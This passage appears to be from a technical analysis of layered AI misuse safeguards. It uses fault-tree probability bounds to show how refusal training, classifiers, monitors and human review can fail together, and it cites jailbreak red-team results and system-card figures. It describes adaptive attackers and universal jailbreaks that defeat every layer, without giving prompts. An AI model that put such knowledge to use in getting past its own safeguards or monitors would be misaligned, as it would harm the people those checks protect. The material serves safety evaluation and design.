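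Adaptation also changes the overlap, because someone who keeps rewording a request stops when one version gets past every layer, and can then reuse or share it. Eslamimehr's threat model includes people who vary their wording and their sessions, but in the formula, the shared degradation is an event with a fixed maximum probability. For a person who has found a wording that defeats every layer, that probability is close to 1 until the company changes a layer or closes the account. A γ estimated from ordinary traffic is of little use for estimating the risk from this person.

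Putting the 90% success rates straight into an AND gate would be a mistake, however, because the attackers in that study tailored their methods to one defence at a time. If attackers got past each of three layers on 90% of the same attempts, they would get past all three on 70% to 90% of them, whatever the dependence between layers, and the stack would give little protection. But the model itself may refuse a request tuned to confuse a classifier, so the joint rate could be much lower than 70%. To measure the joint rate, testers have to let people adapt to the complete stack and count the attempts that every layer misses.

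## Interval widths for stacks of three, four and five misuse safeguards

Without a joint test, an analyst has only a separate miss rate for each layer. Suppose that, on the same set of harmful attempts, the five safeguards in the small misuse tree have miss rates of 0.20 for refusal training, 0.10 for the classifier, 0.30 for account monitoring, 0.40 for human review and 0.50 for access screening. These are round numbers for illustration. OpenAI's recent system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, give rates for refusals and classifiers but not for the other three layers.

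### Exact rates

| Stack | Independence product | Dependence-free interval | Upper end divided by product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, classifier, account monitoring | 0.006 | [0, 0.10] | 17 |
| Those three and human review | 0.0024 | [0, 0.10] | 42 |
| Those four and access screening | 0.0012 | [0, 0.10] | 83 |
| Account monitoring, human review, access screening | 0.06 | [0, 0.30] | 5 |

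In the first row, 6 of 1,000 attempts get through if the layers fail independently. Without that assumption, the number could be anywhere from 0 to 100. The upper limit is 100 because the classifier misses 100 attempts, and refusal training and account monitoring, which miss 200 and 300, could both miss those same 100.

Adding human review, which misses 40% of attempts, cuts the product in the second row from 6 to 2.4 in 1,000. The interval stays the same because the reviewers miss 400 of every 1,000 attempts, and the 100 that the classifier misses could all be among them. If reviewers read only conversations that an automatic layer has flagged, they catch nothing that the other layers miss, and the product goes back to 6 in 1,000.

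Access screening halves the product in the third row, again without changing the interval. The upper end is 83 times the product, up from 17 times for three layers.

The last row leaves out the two strongest layers. The upper end of its interval is 0.30, so those three safeguards together have a worse guarantee than the classifier alone.

### Uncertain rates

Now suppose the tests give only ranges: 0.10 to 0.30 for refusal training, 0.05 to 0.20 for the classifier, 0.20 to 0.50 for account monitoring, 0.30 to 0.60 for human review and 0.40 to 0.80 for access screening. Under the rule for ranges, the upper end of the stack's interval is the lowest of the safeguards' upper limits.

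| Layers | Independence, exact rates | Independence, ranges | No assumption, exact rates | No assumption, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.006 | [0.001, 0.03] | [0, 0.10] | [0, 0.20] |
| Four | 0.0024 | [0.0003, 0.018] | [0, 0.10] | [0, 0.20] |
| Five | 0.0012 | [0.00012, 0.0144] | [0, 0.10] | [0, 0.20] |

For three independent layers, the lower end is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001 and the upper end is 0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.03, so the ratio width (upper end divided by lower end) is 30. Human review and access screening each double it, because the top of each range is twice the bottom, so five layers have a ratio width of 120. The absolute width shrinks from 0.029 with three layers to 0.014 with five. Without the independence assumption, the classifier's upper limit of 0.20 sets the upper end in every row. Refusal training might be the stronger layer, but these tests don't establish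 that.

We can separate the two sources of uncertainty by calculating how far each one alone raises the interval's upper end above the product of the exact rates.

| Source of uncertainty | Three layers | Four layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates only | 5 times | 7.5 times | 12 times |
| Dependence only | 17 times | 42 times | 83 times |
| Both | 33 times | 83 times | 167 times |

The first row grows because each extra layer adds uncertainty. The second grows faster because each extra layer lowers the product but doesn't change the upper end. Once dependence is unknown, only the classifier's range matters, and the top of that range is twice 0.10. The third row is therefore always twice the second, and the two effects don't multiply.

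Testing each layer well enough to confirm all five exact rates would lower the upper end only from 0.20 to 0.10. Showing that the layers fail independently would lower it to 0.0144, even if the rates stayed as uncertain as they are now, but testing the layers separately cannot show independence.

### Which improvement lowers the upper end

Halving any one miss rate halves the five-layer product, from 0.0012 to 0.0006. How much the upper end of the interval changes depends on which layer the company improves.

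| Layer whose miss rate the company halves | Upper end, exact rates | Upper end, ranges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Refusal training | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Classifier | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Account monitoring | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Human review | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Access screening | 0.10 | 0.20 |

When the miss rates are exact, the classifier's rate alone sets the upper end of the stack's interval. Halving refusal training's rate to 0.10 would only match the classifier's, so the upper end would not change. When the rates are ranges, halving refusal training's rate would give it a range of 0.05 to 0.15. Its upper limit would then be below the classifier's, so refusal training would set the upper end of the stack's interval.

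The last three layers would need much larger improvements to lower the upper end. With exact rates, account monitoring's miss rate would have to fall below a third of its present value, human review's below a quarter, and access screening's below a fifth.

The classifier is also the most important layer for the company to keep running. If it stops, the upper end with exact rates rises from 0.10 to 0.20, while losing any other single layer leaves the upper end unchanged.

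A company can also lower the upper end through better testing, without improving the safeguards. If a larger test narrows the classifier's range to between 0.08 and 0.12, the upper end drops from 0.20 to 0.12. If a joint test finds that 3% of attempts get past both refusal training and the classifier, the upper end falls to 0.03, which is lower than halving the classifier's miss rate would achieve.

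*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives individual and joint failure probabilities for an invented example, a caregiver robot with three safety layers. The layers fail with probabilities 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. Each pair fails together with probability 0.02, on the reasoning that the layers share a language model, and all three fail together with probability 0.004. The robot is safe only if every layer works, so the failures combine through an OR gate. The last column applies the same figures to a redundant stack.

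| What the analyst knows | At least one layer fails (OR) | All three fail (AND) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rates | [0.10, 0.23] | [0, 0.05] |
| Separate and pairwise rates | [0.17, 0.19] | [0, 0.02] |
| The triple rate as well | 0.174 | 0.004 |
| Separate rates, assuming independence | 0.213 | 0.0004 |

The pairwise rates nearly determine the OR gate's probability, leaving an interval whose upper end is 1.12 times its lower end. They reduce the upper end of the AND gate's interval by more than half, but its lower end is still zero. Assuming independence overstates the OR probability by about a fifth and understates the AND probability by a factor of ten.

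### Equal rates, from strong layers to weak ones

Equal rates make it easier to see how the interval changes with the quality of the layers.

| Miss rate of every layer | Three layers | Four layers | Five layers | Upper end divided by product, for three, four and five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0, 0.1] | [0, 0.1] | [0, 0.1] | 100, 1,000 and 10,000 |
| 0.25 | [0, 0.25] | [0, 0.25] | [0, 0.25] | 16, 64 and 256 |
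| 0.5 | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | 4, 8 and 16 |
| 0.8 | [0.4, 0.8] | [0.2, 0.8] | [0, 0.8] | 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4 |
| 0.9 | [0.7, 0.9] | [0.6, 0.9] | [0.5, 0.9] | 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5 |

The last column falls steeply from top to bottom. Assuming independence is most dangerous for a stack of good safeguards, where the true joint miss rate could be thousands of times the product of the individual miss rates. For layers that miss 90% of attempts, the true rate is at most 1.5 times the product.

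The row for 0.8 contains the first intervals that start above zero. Each layer stops 20% of attempts, so three layers stop at most 60% even if they never stop the same attempt, and at least 40% get through. A fourth layer lowers that minimum to 20%, and a fifth lowers it to exactly zero. If each layer misses 90% of attempts, even five layers let through at least half.

Layers can be this weak against one kind of attack and much stronger against another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* works through an example with invented rates for a model's refusals, a classifier on the user's input and a filter on the output. When the user types the attack, the three miss 40%, 30% and 50%. The product is 0.06 and the interval is [0, 0.30]. When the attack is hidden in a retrieved document, it rarely reaches the input classifier, and the book's figures imply miss rates of 80%, 95% and 55%.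 The product is 0.42 and the interval is [0.30, 0.55], so the three layers let through at least 30% of the hidden attacks, though they might stop every direct one.

The book then adds a defence designed for hidden attacks, a second model that reads the untrusted documents but has no permission to act on them. It misses 10% of these attacks. Adding it lowers the product to 0.042 and the upper end of the interval from 0.55 to 0.10, with the lower end at 0.

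### Working backwards from 1 in 1,000

Suppose a company wants at most 1 harmful attempt in 1,000 to get through. The illustrative five-layer stack slightly exceeds this limit even if its layers are independent, because their miss rates multiply to 0.0012. To meet the target with independent, equally good layers, each layer's miss rate must be at most 0.10 in a stack of three, about 0.177 in a stack of four, and 0.25 in a stack of five (0.25⁵ is 0.00098).

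Without an independence assumption, a stack is guaranteed to meet the target only if at least one layer has a miss probability of 0.001 or less. If every layer has a miss probability of 0.25, the upper end of the interval is 0.25 regardless of the number of layers, which is 250 times the target. Even the ten techniques in Dung and Mai's example would exceed the target by a factor of 100 in the worst case.

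A company with more layers can meet the target with weaker ones, but weaker layers raise the worst-case failure probability. Three layers that each fail with probability 0.10 and five that each fail with probability 0.25 both meet the target if failures are independent. Without that assumption, the upper end of the interval is 0.10 for the three-layer stack and 0.25 for the five-layer stack.

Under Eslamimehr's formula for a shared degradation, the five-layer design can tolerate very little dependence. The product of the five layers' miss rates is already 0.00098, and the limit is 0.001, so the degradation may be present on at most about 1 attempt in 42,600. If each layer had a miss rate of 0.10, the product would be 0.00001, and the degradation could be present on up to about 1 attempt in 1,010.

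### What the tests would cost

A layer that misses nothing in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a procedure for deciding whether the evidence justifies deploying an AI system, gives the standard calculation. If a layer's true miss rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts produce no miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 0.10 and 29 attempts, that chance is 4.7%, so a tester who sees no miss in 29 attempts can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.10. At the same confidence, showing that the rate is below 0.01 takes 299 attempts without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.001 takes 2,995.

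A small test with no misses is weak evidence that a control works. In Srivastava's invented example, testers force a customer-service agent to attempt 25 refunds above its limit, and a separate control blocks all 25. The upper end of the 95% interval for the control's miss rate is still 13.7%, above the 10% maximum the company had set in advance. With 60 attempts and no misses, the upper end falls to 6.0%.

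The confidence level also applies to each layer separately. If a company tests five layers at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one of the five limits is wrong can be as high as 25%, so the company can claim only 75% confidence that all five hold. To claim 95% for all five, it must test each at 99%. For a limit of 0.25, this raises the number of clean trials needed per layer from 11 to 17.

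| Layers, assuming independence | Equal miss rate that meets the target | Confidence for each layer | Clean trials per layer | Clean trials in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.10 | 98.3% | 39 | 117 |
| Four | 0.177 | 98.75% | 23 | 92 |
| Five | 0.25 | 99% | 17 | 85 |

If the layers fail independently, every row supports a joint miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000 with at least 95% confidence. The total number of trials falls as layers are added because each layer needs only a looser bound on its own miss rate. None of these trials tests whether the layers fail independently.

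Without assuming that the layers fail independently, one layer must pass 2,995 trials without a miss, about 35 times the total for the five-layer design. The company should choose that layer before testing begins. If it tests all five at 95% confidence and then uses the lowest limit, it can claim only 75% confidence, because the lowest limit is the most likely to be too low by luck.

The company could instead run 2,995 attempts through the whole stack. If none gets through, the joint miss rate is below 0.001 with 95% confidence, regardless of how the layers depend on each other or how weak each one is. Showing this for a single layer would take the same number of clean trials, but here each trial involves every safeguard, including the human reviewers.

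A stack that barely meets the target will probably fail such a test. Five independent layers, each with a miss rate of 0.25, would have only about a 5% chance of no misses in 2,995 attempts, compared with about 74% for a stack with a true joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000. After one miss, the tester needs about 4,740 attempts in total to support the same limit.

Srivastava's counts assume independent trials that resemble real use, and fifty rewordings of one request are closer to one trial than to fifty. Srivastava acknowledges that in misuse cases attackers also respond to the system and its controls, so a result holds only for the version and level of effort tested. Human review is particularly hard to test this way. Srivastava would give a company credit for it only after a test with planted errors at a realistic workload, because a reviewer who approves almost everything provides little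 protection.

For two controls that might fail together, Srivastava defaults to the interval that assumes nothing about their dependence. A company may multiply their failure probabilities only after it has demonstrated that the controls are independent. The framework is a proposal that nobody has yet tried in practice.

### Published rates: ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, gives figures for three safeguards against biological misuse. On hard prompts written by biosafety specialists, the trained model gave a safe answer 87.9% of the time. A fast classifier recognized 96.0% of biology-related content and passed it to a slower reasoning monitor, which recognized 83.8% of the dangerous material in its test.

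The corresponding miss rates are 12.1%, 4.0% and 16.2%, and it is tempting to multiply them to get 0.08%. This uses the wrong gate. The monitor sees only what the classifier passes on, so dangerous content gets past the pair if either one misses it. In a harm tree, the classifier and the monitor belong under an OR gate, and that gate is one input to the AND gate with refusal training:

- The dangerous answer reaches the user (AND gate)
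  - the model gives a dangerous answer
  - the automatic check lets it through (OR gate)
    - the classifier does not recognize the topic
    - the monitor does not recognize the danger

The OR gate gives 19.6% under independence and between 16.2% and 20.2% when the dependence is unknown. Multiplying 19.6% by the model's 12.1% miss rate gives 2.4%, which is 30 times the figure from the wrong gate. With no assumption about dependence, the joint miss rate is between 0 and 12.1%. Unknown dependence changes the OR gate's result by a factor of at most 1.25, while the AND gate's lower bound is zero.

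OpenAI tested each part on different material. The monitor's test included attacks that an earlier version had missed, so the monitor may do better on ordinary attempts. The model gave safe answers to 96.9% of prompts that resembled real traffic. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a critical commentary on the card, judges the defences moderately robust and warns that sophisticated users may succeed more often than these rates suggest. FAR.AI, a safety organization that tested the system for 40 hours, found three partial weaknesses, each of which got past some layers but not all. It also warned that the defence relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

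### Published rates: GPT-5.6

OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 allows a fuller calculation. It reports the two-tier monitor's combined performance, so the figure already accounts for the OR gate. These are the biology results for Sol, one of the three GPT-5.6 models.

| Layer | Share that the layer handled correctly | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, severe requests | 94.3% | 5.7% |
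| Refusal training, dual-use requests | 91.1% | 8.9% |
| Monitor, reading prompts | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Monitor, reading answers | 89.7% | 10.3% |
| Monitor, overall | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Account enforcement, manual review, access programs | not published | anywhere from 0 to 100% |

Dual-use requests concern work with both legitimate and harmful uses. The first two rows come from the model without its monitors, and the next three from the monitors without the model's refusals.

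The card does not define "overall", but the overall figure is higher than both of its parts, so it cannot be their average. It probably counts an example as caught if the monitor flags either the prompt or the answer. If so, and if all three figures cover the same examples, the two scans form a redundant pair with a measured joint miss rate of 5.2%. That is four times the product of their individual miss rates (1.3%) and about halfway up their interval of [0, 10.3%].

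For cybersecurity, the prompt scan missed 25.1%, the answer scan missed 20.2%, and the overall miss rate was 19.4%, which is 96% of the way up the interval. On the same reading, the prompt scan caught almost nothing that the answer scan missed.

For severe biology requests, the joint miss rate of the whole stack depends on what one assumes:

| Calculation | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| Refusal training × prompt scan × answer scan | 0.07% |
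| Refusal training × monitor overall | 0.30% |
| No assumption about dependence | 0 to 5.7% |

The first line treats all three as independent, which the overall figure contradicts. The second assumes only that the monitor's misses are independent of the model's. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", but the card has no joint result for the two. Karne found that monitors mostly catch what models already refuse, which is a reason to expect some overlap.

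The last line uses 5.7% instead of 5.2% because the two rates come from different tests. The stack can miss at most 5.7% of the requests in the refusal test, the share that refusal training missed, and at most 5.2% of the requests in the monitor's test. The lowest limit that holds for every mixture of the two sets is therefore 5.7%. The strongest-layer rule would give 5.2% only if OpenAI had run both layers on the same attempts.

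Account enforcement, manual review and access programs do not change the upper end of the interval. None has a published miss rate, so each enters the calculation with a range of 0 to 1, and a layer that might stop nothing cannot lower the upper end. They may well stop some of the remaining attempts, but the card has no figure for how many.

### What OpenAI's layer tests left out

The GPT-5.6 figures come from tests on fixed sets of examples, in which nobody rewrote a request after seeing it fail. The refusal test used artificial prompts, red-team prompts and real traffic. The monitor's test used artificial examples, conversations from the company's own investigations, and borderline and high-risk cases from real traffic.

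OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Sol refused only 10.3% of severe biological requests that attacking models had written to get past earlier GPT models. Its miss rate on those requests was 89.7%, compared with 5.7% in its own system card. The later model, Astra, refused 98.2%, with a 95% interval from 96.8% to 99.5%. As OpenAI points out, these prompts don't represent ordinary traffic, but they are the kind a determined attacker might send. The monitor's 5.2% rate for Sol was measured on other material, so it is little guide to how the monitor would perform on them.

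OpenAI also tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards together, on hacking tasks. Its automated search found a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that defeats a model's safeguards across many tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under this jailbreak. With the safeguards running, the attack succeeded on 10.0% at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened them, though that last result covers only this one attack. The UK AI Security Institute found other universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests, often within hours, and expected further testing to find more.

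For biology, the Astra card reports that an outside organization, SecureBio, tested the complete system. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol, so the joint miss rates are 17.1% and 33.8%. Sol's miss rate is about six times the 5.7% upper end from its own card. Sol's two figures are compatible because they concern different requests, and SecureBio's list may include some that OpenAI allows. SecureBio also noted that the answers the model gave varied in risk.

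However the layers depend on each other, a stack cannot miss more than any one of its layers does on the same attempts, so each of Sol's layers in that test must have missed at least 33.8% of SecureBio's requests. For Astra the minimum is 17.1%, although its refusal training missed only 0.2% of severe requests and 3.0% of dual-use requests in OpenAI's own test.

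## Putting safeguard stacks into a tree with several routes and many attempts

A person who fails to get past one stack can look for another route or try the same stack again. A harm tree represents either option with an OR gate above the stack's AND gate.

Suppose a person who wants dangerous help has three routes, which succeed with probabilities 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The probability that at least one succeeds lies in [0.03, 0.06], and it is 0.0589 if the routes are independent. If the dependence is unknown, this probability is uncertain by a factor of two.

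Suppose the third route is instead the three-layer stack of refusal training, a classifier and account monitoring. The stack's failure probability is 0.006 if the layers fail independently, but can lie anywhere in [0, 0.10] if nothing is assumed about their dependence. Using that interval, the total becomes [0.02, 0.13], and the ratio of its upper bound to its lower bound rises from 2 to 6.5. Without the other two routes, the ratio would be infinite because the stack's lower bound is 0.

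### What an unguarded route does

A smaller tree has only two routes. Everyone who wants the help tries the ordinary service once, where the stack runs. One person in 20 also finds a channel with no safeguards and always gets the help there. The share of people who get the help lies in [0.05, 0.15]. Even if the stack stops everybody, 5% still get the help through the unguarded channel. The share reaches 0.15 when the stack misses as many people as its classifier does, which is 10%, and none of them found the channel.

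| Probability of success by the unguarded route | Total | Ratio width |
|---|---|---|
| No such route | [0, 0.10] | infinite |
| 0.001 | [0.001, 0.101] | 101 |
| 0.01 | [0.01, 0.11] | 11 |
| 0.05 | [0.05, 0.15] | 3 |
| 0.20 | [0.20, 0.30] | 1.5 |

The absolute width is 0.10 in every row. An unguarded route limits the ratio width only because it raises the lowest possible total. Closing the route at 0.05 would lower both ends of the interval, even though it would make the ratio width infinite again.

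For a company with that route open, the better fix depends on how the layers' failures are related. Halving the classifier's miss rate puts the total in [0.05, 0.10], and closing the route puts it in [0, 0.10], so the worst case is 0.10 either way. If the layers are independent, the stack lets through only 0.006. Closing the route then lowers the total by at least 0.044, while halving the classifier's miss rate lowers it by at most 0.003.

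If every route is guarded, the lower end returns to zero. Two routes with separate stacks of this kind give [0, 0.20], and three give [0, 0.30]. If all the layers and routes were independent, the probability of getting past at least one of the three stacks would be 0.018, about a seventeenth of 0.30.

The floor also assumes that both routes lead to equally serious harm. Srivastava gives a version of the OR limits for expected losses. If someone who succeeds by two routes causes only the larger of the two losses, the total expected loss lies between the largest single expected loss and the sum of the expected losses. Suppose the unguarded route leads to a weak model whose help causes 1 unit of harm, and the stack protects a strong model whose help causes 10. The unguarded route contributes 0.05 and the stack anywhere from 0 to 1, so the total lies in [0.05, 1.05]. The ratio width is 21 instead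 of 3, so the dependence between the layers again matters a great deal.

The floor is also not fixed, because attackers respond to the controls, as Srivastava acknowledges. A stronger stack may lead more people to look for the unguarded channel. If one person in 10 finds it instead of one in 20, the interval rises to [0.10, 0.20], even though the stack is no worse.

### A hundred attempts

Repeated attempts on one stack are also inputs to an OR gate, since one success is enough. There may be hundreds of them. If each attempt gets through with probability 0.006 and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰, or about 0.45. With no assumption about dependence, this probability could be anywhere from 0.006 to 0.6.

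If 1,000 people each make 100 attempts, 600 attempts succeed on average, whatever the dependence between attempts. At the lower end of the interval, 6 people succeed 100 times each, as might happen if each person kept resending the same text to a system that always treats it the same way. At the upper end, 600 people succeed once each. Expected harm is the same in both cases if every success adds the same amount, but it is 100 times higher at the upper end if only a person's first success does harm.

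The ratio width of an OR gate is still at most the number of inputs, but with 100 inputs this guarantees only a factor of 100, which is weak. Most of that range is on the favorable side of the independence value, 0.45. The upper end, 0.6, is a third higher, and the lower end, 0.006, is 75 times lower.

If an analyst doesn't know how the stack's layers depend on each other, the probability that a given attempt gets through could be anywhere in [0, 0.10]. The probability that at least one of 100 attempts gets through could then be anywhere in [0, 1]. Ten attempts already give that interval, because ten times 0.10 is 1. A stack has no guaranteed chance of surviving 100 attempts unless it is known to stop each one with probability above 0.99.

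Experiments suggest that attempts are neither independent nor identical. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model, with the wording unchanged. One answer to each request produced no successes. After 100 answers to each, 25 of the 50 requests had at least one answer that an AI evaluator scored as a specific and convincing reply. (A cruder check, which only looked for refusal phrases, counted all 50.)

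If every answer to every request had the same chance of being useful, that chance would be about 0.7%, and another 100 answers per request would raise the share of requests usefully answered at least once to about 75%. If the model would never usefully answer the other 25 requests, another 100 answers would add nothing. The figure after 100 answers fits both cases. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how the number of successes grows with the number of attempts, which would distinguish the two explanations.

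Differences of this kind make the total lower than it would be under independence. Suppose the average rate of 0.006 comes from one person in ten who succeeds on 6% of attempts, while the other nine never succeed. After 100 attempts each, nearly all of the skilled tenth have succeeded at least once, so the total is 0.10 instead of 0.45.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured the dependence between attempts. They ran the same automated attack several separate times against a model with no safeguards and recorded which of 100 harmful behaviors each run obtained. The attack succeeded on about 74% of the behaviors, and the correlation between two runs was 0.62. With those figures, two runs would obtain at least one success on about 81% of the behaviors, compared with 93% if the runs were independent, because the second run mostly succeeded on the same behaviors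 as the first.

### The formula 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

A published formula puts the two gates together. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers N attempts against n defences that each fail with probability p, and gives the probability of at least one breach as

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.

The term pⁿ at the AND gate assumes that the layers fail independently, and the exponent N assumes that the attempts are independent too. Lohn notes that today's large-scale attacks, such as worms, usually all succeed or all fail against a given target, and asks what would happen if AI made every attempt original.

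The conclusion is reassuring for defenders because the number of attempts a system can withstand grows exponentially with the number of layers. When L is small, that number is about L/pⁿ. In Lohn's example, ten layers that each fail 43% of the time hold the probability of a breach to 0.001 over five attempts. By the same formula, 25 such layers would do the same over a million attempts.

The table drops the assumptions one at a time, for layers with a miss rate of 0.1 and 100 attempts.

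| Assumption | Three layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and attempts both independent | 0.095 | 0.001 |
| Only the layers independent | [0.001, 0.1] | [0.00001, 0.001] |
| Only the attempts independent | [0, 0.99997] | [0, 0.99997] |
| Nothing about either | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

Allowing dependence between attempts hardly raises the worst-case probability, but allowing it between layers raises that probability almost to 1, and the two extra layers then make no difference. The reassuring exponential therefore comes entirely from multiplying the layers' miss rates, which assumes that the layers are independent.

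Alotaibi and Ahmed's measurements are also evidence against that step. They surrounded a model with seven safeguards and compared attacks on the whole stack with estimates that combined the safeguards measured one at a time. Wherever the comparison was precise enough to decide, the combined estimate was too low. It was also too low for how often the stack refused harmless requests, at 0.60 against a measured 0.83. Overlap between refusals would have made the measured rate lower than the estimate, so something else must have raised it. One layer can alter the prompt that later layers receive, which changes the later layers' rates. Even an interval that assumes nothing about dependence can miss the true rate if its inputs come from layers tested outside the stack.

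Attackers who learn break both assumptions. Lohn analyses the case where a defence, once beaten, stays beaten for that attacker. Two defences that each fail 2% of the time then hold out for an average of 98 attempts, compared with 2,500 under the formula for independent attempts. Five such defences hold out for an average of 245 attempts, compared with more than 300 million under the formula. Each new layer adds to the attacker's work instead of multiplying it. The OR limits still hold for an attacker who learns, but only if the analyst enters the success rate of every attempt, because the rate on the first is a poor guide to the rate on the hundredth.

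Lohn relies on detection against such attackers. With 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, a 5% chance of detection per attempt and 100,000 attackers, the probability that anyone gets through unnoticed is below 5%. For one attacker, staying unnoticed throughout is an AND gate with about 285 inputs, one for each attempt. If the attempts are independent, its probability is 0.95 to the power of 285, which is less than one in two million. With no assumption about dependence, that probability could be as high as 0.95, because the monitoring might notice 5% of attackers on every attempt and the other 95% never. At least one of the 100,000 would then almost certainly get through unnoticed.

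*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates how long each person keeps trying, rather than counting attempts, and uses curves for the probability of success after a given time, with and without safeguards. The simulation also includes a date on which a universal jailbreak becomes public. From then on, every attacker can use the same jailbreak, so their successes share a cause.

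### One classifier on two routes

Companies often run the same safeguard on several routes. Suppose one classifier protects two routes, each route also has its own safeguard, and all three safeguards have a miss rate of 0.1. Calculated gate by gate, the failure probability is in [0, 0.1] for each route and in [0, 0.2] for the OR gate above them.

That upper end is impossible if a single miss by the classifier opens both routes at once. Rewriting the tree so that the classifier appears only once halves the upper end to 0.1, as it did for the battery that two pumps shared. With ten routes behind the classifier, the gate-by-gate upper end would be 1, but the rewritten tree would still give 0.1.

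For trees with independent events, Jahanian describes this step as factoring out whatever is common to every combination that causes the top event, bounding the remainder, and multiplying the common part back in. Under independence, the step makes little difference here. Treating the two routes as separate gives 0.0199, and factoring out the shared classifier gives 0.019. *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* (2024) warns that the ordinary method of multiplying from the bottom up works only when branches share no events. When they do share events, the calculation that assumes nothing about dependence still gives valid bounds, but they are wider than necessary.

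Whether a shared classifier can be taken out of the branches depends on what the person sends. If the same request goes down both routes and the classifier always gives the same verdict on it, there is a single miss. If the person words the request differently on each route, the classifier has two chances to miss, which are separate events with the same rate, so the upper end is 0.2 again. Sharing a safeguard therefore doesn't by itself justify taking it out of the branches.

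The same distinction applies to repeated attempts. Suppose a classifier reads only the request and misses 10% of requests, while a model's refusals fail with a fresh 20% chance each time it answers. If the two are independent, one attempt succeeds with probability 0.02. A person who sends the same request 100 times will almost certainly get past the refusals at least once, so the probability of success rises to 0.10, the classifier's miss rate. It cannot rise further unless the person changes the wording. The classifier may miss any new version, so the upper end climbs towards 1 as the person tries more of them.

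### Finding the gate that matters most

Shared events should come out of the branches first, where that is allowed, because the width they add to the top interval would otherwise look like the effect of unknown dependence. The analyst can then fix the dependence at one gate at a time, recalculate, and see how much the interval shrinks. Ferson and Tucker (2006) call this "pinching" in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers* and apply it to a model's uncertain inputs, partly to find which further measurements would improve an estimate most.

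In the table, pinching a gate means assuming that its inputs are independent. The stack is the one with the product 0.006.

| Tree | No assumption | Layers independent | Routes or attempts independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack and an unguarded route at 0.05 | [0.05, 0.15] | [0.05, 0.056] | [0.05, 0.145] |
| The same, with two more known routes at 0.01 and 0.02 | [0.05, 0.18] | [0.05, 0.086] | [0.078, 0.170] |
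| 100 attempts on the stack | [0, 1] | [0.006, 0.6] | [0, 0.99997] |

In the first two trees, most of the interval's width comes from unknown dependence at the AND gate. In the tree with the two extra routes, knowing the dependence at that gate removes 72% of the width, compared with 29% for the OR gate.

For trees of this shape there is a shortcut. Let the routes with known probabilities have the sum R and the largest of them be r, and let U be the sum of the strongest layers' miss rates over all the stacks. If every stack's interval starts at zero and R + U is at most 1, the top event lies in [r, R + U], and

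absolute width = (R − r) + U.

The term R − r comes from not knowing how the known routes into the OR gate depend on one another, and U comes from the stacks. In the tree with four routes, R − r is 0.03 and U is 0.10, so the stacks contribute more. The OR gate contributes more in a tree with twenty known routes at 0.01 each and a stack whose strongest layer misses 2%. The interval there is [0.01, 0.22], with 0.19 of the width from the routes and 0.02 from the stack.

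When U/r is small, dependence inside the stacks hardly changes the total in relative terms. For example, if a stack's strongest layer misses 1 in 1,000 and an unguarded route has probability 0.05, the total lies in [0.05, 0.051]. In the pressure tank tree that Ferson and colleagues used, relay K2 served as the unguarded route and kept the total within a factor of 4.5.

Many attempts complicate the rule, because the miss rate of a stack's strongest safeguard counts toward U once for each attempt. The effect of pinching also depends on the value chosen. In the last row of the table, assuming independent attempts barely narrows the interval. If evidence showed that all 100 attempts always had the same outcome, the interval would shrink from [0, 1] to [0, 0.10]. Fixing the AND gate at its independence product leaves a width of 0.594.

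A gate higher in the tree can reduce the lower bound to zero. Suppose the harm also requires that the person is able to use the help, and that 4% of people are. The AND gate turns [0.05, 0.15] into [0, 0.04], because possibly none of the people who get the help can use it. If the 4% is instead the share able to use the help *among those who get it*, the chain rule applies and the interval is [0.002, 0.006]. The lower bound then stays above zero, and the ratio width is still 3.
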